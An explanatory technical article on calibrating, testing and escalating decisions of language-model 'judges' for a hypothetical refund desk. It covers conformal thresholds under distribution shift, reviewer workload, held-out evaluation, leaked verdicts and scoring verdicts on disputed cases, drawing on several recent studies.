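Random splits make calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the results for these three methods are little evidence of how they perform on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a judge is wrong on 2 percent of the familiar cases it accepts and 30 percent of the unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of accepted cases are unfamiliar, the error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 percent. If half are, it is 16 percent with the same judge. The error rate exceeds a certified limit of 5 percent once unfamiliar cases make up about 11 percent of those accepted.

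In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds under shift. They used two small Qwen3 models that choose from a list of options, as Jev does. They set the thresholds on familiar tasks and two practice shifts, then tested each model 27 times, on nine kinds of shifted data after each of three training runs. The target error rate was 10 percent. Each cell gives the smaller model's result first.

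| Rule for accepting a verdict | Coverage (%) | Error among accepted (%) | Tests above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43.4 / 55.5 | 16.0 / 7.7 | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal set with one option | 53.6 / 73.8 | 24.5 / 12.1 | 14 / 9 |
| Learned risk score | 37.9 / 55.8 | 6.4 / 4.8 | 5 / 3 |

The learned score predicts errors from several signals, including the number of options and the gap between the top two. It probably did better because a probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with 77. But no score made the smaller model reliable on two of the new tasks, where even its most confident 5 percent of decisions were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time. With a 5 percent error target, the full system could rarely certify any threshold, so it answered almost nothing.

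One test removed the right option from the list, leaving only wrong answers. The full system abstained on only about 40 percent of these cases. A refund desk would have the same problem if its judge could only grant or deny a refund when the right response was to rebook the guest. The options should therefore include "none of these".

Saeed and colleagues also looked for shift in a stream of cases. When only the frequencies of the right answers changed, confidence scores and distance measures almost never detected the change, because each case still looked familiar. A test that compared how often the model gave each answer recently and earlier detected 95 percent of these changes for the smaller model and 99 percent for the larger, after about 36 cases. The test also gave false alarms in 6 and 10 percent of streams without a shift. Distance from past cases can still trigger a review, but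 including it in the confidence score led to more tests above target.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If only the frequencies of known kinds of case have changed, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the new frequency of its kind divided by the old one. A verdict enters the set if

(w₀ + Σ wᵢ over calibration cases that fit at least as badly) ÷ (w₀ + Σ wᵢ over all calibration cases) > α

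where w₀ is the weight of the new case. When all weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

The storm raises power cuts from one claim in fifty to one in three, so each power-cut claim in the calibration set gets a weight of about 16.7 and every other claim gets 0.68. If 20 of 1,000 calibration claims are power cuts, those 20 carry a third of the total weight, and a few odd ones can change the prediction sets a great deal.

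The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case that occurs now must have had some chance of occurring before. An out-of-support case has an old frequency of zero, so its weight would be infinite, and there are no calibration cases of that kind. As w₀ grows without limit, the fraction approaches 1 for every verdict, so the set contains them all and the judge abstains. If the system instead classifies the case as an old kind, it may return a single verdict, but the guarantee no longer applies.

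In practice, builders also have to estimate the frequencies. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) gives a method for cases that fall into known groups. It counts the groups in samples of old and new cases, which need no verdicts, and calculates a range for each group's share. The set includes every verdict that any weights within those ranges would admit. The chance that it contains the right verdict is then at least 1 − α, minus an allowance for the ranges being wrong, a penalty for changes within a group, and a penalty for changes in which verdict is right for given facts. Builders cannot tell how large the two penalties are from samples without verdicts.

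The team first tested 336 artificial shifts between known groups, with two possible verdicts and a target of 90 percent. Ordinary conformal sets missed the target in 44 tests and CS-WCP in 13. But CS-WCP gave a single verdict in only 26 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary sets. An ordinary method with a stricter setting missed the target in 16 tests and produced sets about the same size as CS-WCP's, so much of the benefit came from being more cautious.

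Another 336 tests used cases from an entirely different task. Failures fell from 128 to 48, but the sets contained an average of 1.87 of the two possible verdicts, so only about one case in eight got a single verdict.

Reweighting doesn't help if a new law could change the right verdict arbitrarily. Shihab and Afrin prove that, when there are two possible verdicts, a method with a 90 percent guarantee must then return a set containing at least 1.8 of them on average. The set must include the verdict the new law requires 90 percent of the time, and because the method has no way to determine which verdict that is, it must include each one that often. Only claims decided under the new law, or people who know it, can narrow the set.

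### What to escalate

A judge may first send a doubtful case to a stronger model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to GPT-6. With the same threshold of 0.9, it passed on 25 percent of cases on a benchmark of ordinary preferences and 65 percent on one with harder questions on maths, code and reasoning. A threshold that sends people a manageable number of cases on one kind of claim may therefore send them too many on another.

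The researchers recommend setting the threshold using about 100 labelled cases from each kind of work. They choose the loosest threshold that keeps the combined system's accuracy no more than two percentage points below the stronger model's. Applying this limit to a cautious estimate of the loss, instead of the measured loss, cut the risk of exceeding it from about 45 to 5 percent. On two new sets of questions, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly and cost a quarter less, but it had to escalate 74 percent of cases.

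Longer chains of models can save more, though less than it may appear. In one three-model chain that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested, the strongest model supplied 29 percent of the accepted verdicts, but the system called it for about 42 percent of all cases because it also had to examine the cases on which it then abstained.

A stronger model cannot correct an error that it shares with the first model, and some errors can't be detected from a model's confidence. Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse of two answers was written more elaborately. When Jev detected false statements without a reference text, it agreed with human labels only 53.5 percent of the time, although its average confidence was 0.91.

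A refund desk should therefore also escalate some kinds of claim regardless of the confidence score, such as those involving a new type of product or a recently changed rule. The reason for escalating should determine where the case goes. If a fact is missing, the desk should ask the guest or host. If the calculation is difficult, a stronger model may be suitable. N should go to a supervisor with the authority to decide who pays for a software fault.

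The desk also needs to send people a random sample of the verdicts it accepted. Otherwise nobody will notice confident mistakes unless someone appeals.

### The load on reviewers

Most abstention research does not cover what happens to a case after the judge abstains. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* marks cases for human review but does not implement the review. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes the design of the review process as an open problem.

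Reviewers' workload can rise quickly as more cases become unfamiliar. Suppose an AI judge receives 1,000 claims a day and passes 10 percent of familiar claims and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones to reviewers. If the unfamiliar share rises from a tenth to half, reviewers get 350 claims a day instead of 150. At ten minutes per claim, their work grows from 25 to about 58 hours a day.

If the reviewers can handle only 200 claims, the desk could lower the threshold to send them fewer, but it would then lose the certified error rate just when the judge is least reliable. A temporary measure is often safer, such as finding the guest in N another room that night and deciding later who pays. The desk could also group similar claims, so that a supervisor considers forty software lockouts together, although a mistake would then affect all forty.

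### Feeding decisions back

Reviewers' decisions can help the judge decide more cases later. The closest evidence comes from Saeed and colleagues, who retrained their models on 300 labelled examples from each of several new tasks and used another 160 to set each task's new threshold. On one task, where half the requests fitted none of the specific options, the retrained models still answered no cases under the old thresholds. With the new threshold, the smaller model answered 44.5 percent of cases with 4.5 percent error, and the larger one 67 percent with 3.5 percent error.

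On a task with 77 options, both models still abstained on every case. On a third task, one model answered 1.2 percent of cases and got 40 percent of those wrong, while the other answered 7.3 percent and got 27 percent wrong. The smaller model's error rate on its original tasks was 11.6 percent, above the 10 percent target. These figures come from a single training run, but they suggest that 160 cases may be too few to set a reliable threshold.

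Adding to a case base can change the judge's behaviour much faster than retraining. Once a supervisor's decision on N is on file, the judge's confidence in its verdict on the next software lockout may pass the threshold. The judge could then settle hundreds of claims based on that one decision, right or wrong, without further review.

The desk should therefore recalibrate after adding decisions, because the old threshold was set for the old case base. It cannot use only the escalated cases, because those were difficult for the judge and so are not exchangeable with the claims it will decide itself. The desk needs a random sample that includes claims the judge would have decided itself.

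The desk can get such a sample by continuing to send all software lockouts to people for a while and recording what the judge would have decided. Reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts, since their agreement would then be weaker evidence that it was right. The desk can plan in advance to check the first 59 verdicts that the judge would have accepted. If all 59 match the reviewers' decisions, the desk can let the judge take over these claims with 95 percent confidence that it will disagree with reviewers on fewer than 5 percent of those it accepts. The desk must leave the case base and the threshold unchanged during the trial, or the 59 verdicts will not all come from the same judge.

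## Testing a judge on unfamiliar cases

A builder can't test a judge on real software lockout claims until such claims arrive. To find out earlier how the judge handles new kinds of claim, the builder has to hide one kind of old case while building the judge, then test the judge on it.

### Which cases to hold out

Since a random split mostly tests familiar cases, a builder can hold out a whole group instead:

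- For a topic, remove every claim about locks.
- For a period, build the judge from claims decided before March and test it on later ones. This is closest to real use, but several things may change at once, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain.
- For a jurisdiction, remove one country's claims, then supply that country's rules in the test.
- For a combination, remove every claim with both p1 (the guest could not enter) and d2 (a cause outside the host's control), but keep claims with only one of them. This imitates case N, the guest locked out by a software update.

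The hidden cases must stay out of the case base, the examples in the prompt, the data that trained the distance measure and the calibration set. Claims from the same incident should also be hidden together or not at all. If one update locks out 40 guests and 39 of their claims are in the case base, the 40th claim is already familiar.

Holding out a thousand lock claims tests the judge on only one new topic. A better test is to hold out each topic in turn and report the worst result along with the average. If the judge is a language model, its training data may have included text about smart locks, so the topic could be familiar even when the case base contains no lock claims.

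### The shelf life of trained judges

A judge's accuracy can differ between familiar and new questions even when both come from the same source. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained language models to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. One test set reused training questions with fresh answers, and the other had new questions from the same source. A verdict counted as right only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

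The table shows the results, in percent, on competition-style maths problems. The answers came from newer, stronger models, and the judges had trained on answers from the same models.

| Judge | Questions seen in training | New questions | New questions, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2 | 59.3 | 27.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 67.3 | 60.9 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-24B | 81.3 | 71.1 | 38.0 |

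Before training, each model's scores on the two sets were less than a point apart, so the new questions were no harder. The judges had probably learned something about the particular questions as well as how to check an answer, but most of the benefit of training carried over to new questions. On a second test, of general knowledge, the drops were 1 to 4.5 points. The drop would probably be larger on a topic left out of training, since these new questions were of the same kind as the old ones.

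Singh and colleagues also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models. On new maths questions, these judges were 1 to 6 points less accurate with newer models' answers than with older ones. This drop overstates the effect of training on older answers, because the same models lost about 3 to 5 points without any training as judges. Stronger models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot. A builder who splits test cases into familiar and unfamiliar ones should therefore also run an untrained model on both sets.

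Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because the test stays the same. On newer models' answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On older models' answers, training on newer answers instead of older ones changed accuracy by −3.3 to +2.1 points. Retraining a judge for newer answers therefore loses little accuracy on older ones.

### Leaked verdicts

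A judge can also do well on hidden cases because their verdicts were in its training data. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They found in early experiments that models had memorised well-known cases, so they collected 30 judgments on freedom of expression published from April 2025 onwards. But the model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so about half of the judgments could still have been in it.

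The description of a case can leak the verdict too. Raina and colleagues used the facts as the court had written them after hearing both sides, and a court may emphasise facts that support its ruling. They also gave the model a list of the precedents the court had cited, but a judge deciding a new case would have neither that list nor the court's account of the facts.

Testers can check whether a model remembers the cases by asking it for verdicts from only each case's name and date. If it does better than always giving the most common verdict, it probably remembers some of the cases. The refund desk should test its judge on the guest's original complaint, because later notes such as "voucher sent" reveal the decision.

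### Human answers and simple baselines

A single recorded decision is a poor answer key, even for easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people answer each of 315 questions designed to be easy for people. About 20 percent of the answers were wrong, and a reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to mistakes by the people rather than faults in the questions.

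Disagreement about N would be harder to interpret. If three supervisors grant the refund and one denies it, the fourth may have misread the file, assumed a missing fact or disagreed about who should pay. The desk should have the supervisors decide separately, using the same file the judge receives, and ask each for a reason. It can then correct misreadings and fill in missing facts, but it should record any disagreement about who should pay as part of the answer.

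The judge's score then needs comparing with three simpler methods:

1. Always give the commonest verdict.
2. Copy the decision in the nearest past case.
3. Give the same model the written rules but no precedents.

If the judge does no better than the second method, the language model adds no accuracy to the search. If it does no better than the third, the precedents add no accuracy. The audit with swapped precedents showed that precedents can also do harm.

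The human-rights study shows why the first comparison matters. Raina and colleagues report results for 22 of their cases, and the court had found a violation in 77 percent of them. GPT-5.4 predicted the ruling correctly in 82 percent of cases with basic instructions, and in 77 percent with either of two more detailed versions. Always answering "violation", regardless of the facts, would also have scored 77 percent, so the model's best result was better by one case.

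### What to measure

Overall accuracy can hide the failures that matter most for unfamiliar cases. Four other measures help to find them:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by distance | Group the test cases by distance from the nearest past case, and compute accuracy in each group | Whether the judge gets worse as cases become less familiar |
| Error at fixed coverage | Accept the most confident verdicts on a set share of cases, such as 70 percent, and count the errors | Whether the judge's confidence identifies its unreliable verdicts |
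| Stability | Reword the case or change an irrelevant detail, and count how often the verdict stays the same | Whether presentation affects the verdict |
| Response to relevant changes | Change a fact or rule that should reverse the verdict, and count how often it does | Whether the judge uses that fact or rule |

A judge's accuracy may fall as cases get further from its past cases because distant cases are harder for people too, so the builder should also compute how often people agree with each other in each distance group.

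Two judges' error rates are comparable when measured at the same coverage, meaning the share of claims a judge decides. Suppose one judge decides 90 percent of claims with 6 percent error, and another decides 50 percent with 3 percent error. The first may be more accurate at 50 percent coverage, since its error may be only 2 percent on the half of the claims where it is most confident.

Stability and response to relevant changes need to be measured together. A judge that denies every claim is perfectly stable, while one that flips a coin will respond to half of the relevant changes by chance. To catch both, the desk can write several versions of each test case and count the group as passed only if every verdict is right.

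For example, with precedent D (the burst water main) on file, the judge should still grant a refund in N if the guest pays in another currency. It should instead deny the refund if the guest was already inside when the lock failed, because the claim then has the same factors as C.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* uses groups like these, although all the questions in a group test the same skill and none is meant to reverse the answer. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. Kelly and colleagues put each question to a model six times and computed three scores:

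- Single-try accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of tries that are right.
- The score pass^4 is the probability that four tries, drawn at random from the six, are all right. With c right answers, it equals C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).
- Family pass^4 is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores. It gives the probability that all 16 tries across the family are right.

A model that gets five of six tries right has a single-try accuracy of 83 percent, but its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33 percent.

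The five best models had single-try accuracies of 96 to 98 percent and an average family pass^4 of 85.8 percent. The gap was wider for slightly less accurate models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on single tries and 92.4 percent on families, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 and 63.0 percent. Much of this gap follows from the scoring, since one wrong try can fail a whole family. But it matters at a refund desk, where guests will describe equivalent claims differently and should get the same verdict.

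Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families with any wrong answers, all the wrong answers were to a single question. A desk that tests only one wording of each claim will therefore miss many failures.

In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model missed the changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A judge could make the same mistake by treating N as another power cut. The overall scores are less informative about written claims, because 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83 to 97 percent.

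### Problems with settled answers

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran compared language models with professional judges. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. The appeal came from a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

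GPT-4o followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, much like law students who had taken part in the same experiment. The professional judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 and 61 federal judges on which state's law governs a car accident. Depending on the version, the law supplied either a firm rule or a more flexible standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52 percent of cases. *Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but it accepts that judges applying a standard may have been using the discretion it gives them, so some of the 48 percent counted as errors may not be mistakes.

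People also disagree about whether following the law more closely makes a better judge. In a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran call it a strength that human judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad outcomes. They add that GPT-4o decided like students, who are presumably worse judges than professionals. This comparison is weak evidence, because two groups can agree on one appeal without sharing the same faults. Their paper, *Judge AI*, concludes that the answer may depend more on legal philosophy than on progress in AI.

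Both experiments measure whether a judge can find and apply existing law, which is what most refund claims need. They don't test open cases, because their answer keys come from existing law. N has no answer key when only A, B and C are on file. A model could get a perfect score on the car accident case and still invent a firm rule for N without noticing that the desk has never adopted one.

### Questions on which judges disagree

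Appeals with a dissenting opinion are closer to open cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 such appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides. Another 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument per side, and the two arguments came from different advocates.

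This design needs no answer key because each advocate argued for randomly chosen sides. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time. The stronger advocate won 58 to about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 to over 90 percent of the time.

Some influence from advocates is proper, since they may raise points that the judge would have missed. To test whether legal content affected the judge's decisions, Suttle and Lillis had advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave only one copy the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight comparisons, so the legal content had some effect, but the differences were small and only one was statistically significant.

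If advocates barely influence a judge, it may be unable to compare arguments. Of the judges Suttle and Lillis tested, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable on average. But it changed 58 percent of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and it switched sides 82 percent of the time when it read only an argument against its earlier verdict.

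Reversing the order changed between 11 and 58 percent of verdicts across the judges. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its usual verdict 92 percent of the time when it decided the same cases repeatedly without arguments. At that rate, two runs would disagree 8 to 15 percent of the time, so the 11 percent of its verdicts that changed may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97 percent of the time, so two runs would disagree 3 to 6 percent of the time, but reversing the order changed 18 percent of its verdicts. A stability test therefore needs repeated runs of the unchanged case as a control.

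Showing a judge its own earlier verdict can also make it more likely to reverse that verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11 percent of cases after reading only the opposing argument, but in 55 percent when the conversation also included its earlier verdict. These models are no longer current, but a refund desk that lets guests contest a denial should test its own judge with and without the earlier verdict. If the judge reverses itself more often when it sees the verdict, the desk should have it decide the appeal without seeing it, using arguments from both guest and host.

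### Scoring a verdict without an agreed answer

Philosophers dispute whether a case like N has a right answer, but a builder still has to score the judge's verdict. One way is to compare it with the full range of human answers. Suppose reviewers all agree on 60 percent of the test cases and split six to four on the rest. A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen reviewer 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84 percent of the time, which is the highest score any judge can get. The builder should report scores on the agreed and disputed cases separately.

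If the judge gives probabilities, the builder can also compare them with how the reviewers split. When six of ten reviewers would refund N, a judge that puts the probability of a refund at 95 percent is overconfident about what people would decide. But ten reviewers are too few to show whether most people favor a refund or opinion is evenly divided. The reviewers may also all miss the same consideration, and a verdict most people favor can still be unfair.

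Another approach is to grade the judge's reasons. Raina and colleagues argue that a prediction can differ from the court's ruling because the case is ambiguous or the model lacks context, and that courts get their legitimacy from sound reasoning. In one of their cases, about printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that prison staff could not reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for authenticity. GPT-5.4's analysis missed this practical point, and scoring only its verdict would not reveal the omission.

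Three senior law students graded how fully GPT-5.4 carried out each of four steps of legal analysis, on a scale of 1 to 5. A legal expert's description of the steps raised the average grade from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve the predictions. Across all graded answers, the average grade was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, and the correlation between grade and correctness was only 0.08. With so few cases and most grades near the top of the scale, this is weak evidence that good reasoning and correct verdicts are unrelated in general, but it does show that a builder cannot assume one from the other.

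Replacing the students with model graders would save work, but the two groups often ranked the answers differently. Three model graders had an agreement score of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for the students, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But each model's grades correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders are consistent but cannot replace people. The students used a narrow range of grades, which probably lowered both their agreement score and the correlations. Their grades were within one point of each other 87 percent of the time.

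A more basic objection is that an AI judge's stated reasons may not have produced its verdict. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner sees this as one of the main obstacles to replacing human judges. In the human-rights study, GPT-5.4 averaged about 1,700 to 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning, depending on the instructions, but the graders saw only the final explanation. They graded it by comparing it with the court's reasoning, which does not exist for an undecided case.

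A builder can test a judge's reasons by changing the facts they rely on. Suppose the judge denies the refund in N because the host could not have prevented the lockout. The desk could add that the maker had warned the host, who could have postponed the update. If the judge still denies the refund, its stated reason was at best incomplete. The desk can also apply the reason to its other cases. It would conflict with D, where the desk gave a refund even though the host could not have prevented the problem.

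These checks can show that a reason is inconsistent or did not affect the verdict, but they can't show that it is fair. Posner wants people to decide close calls so that others can argue with those people about the result. A builder who agrees should score abstention as correct on an evenly split case and any verdict as an error.
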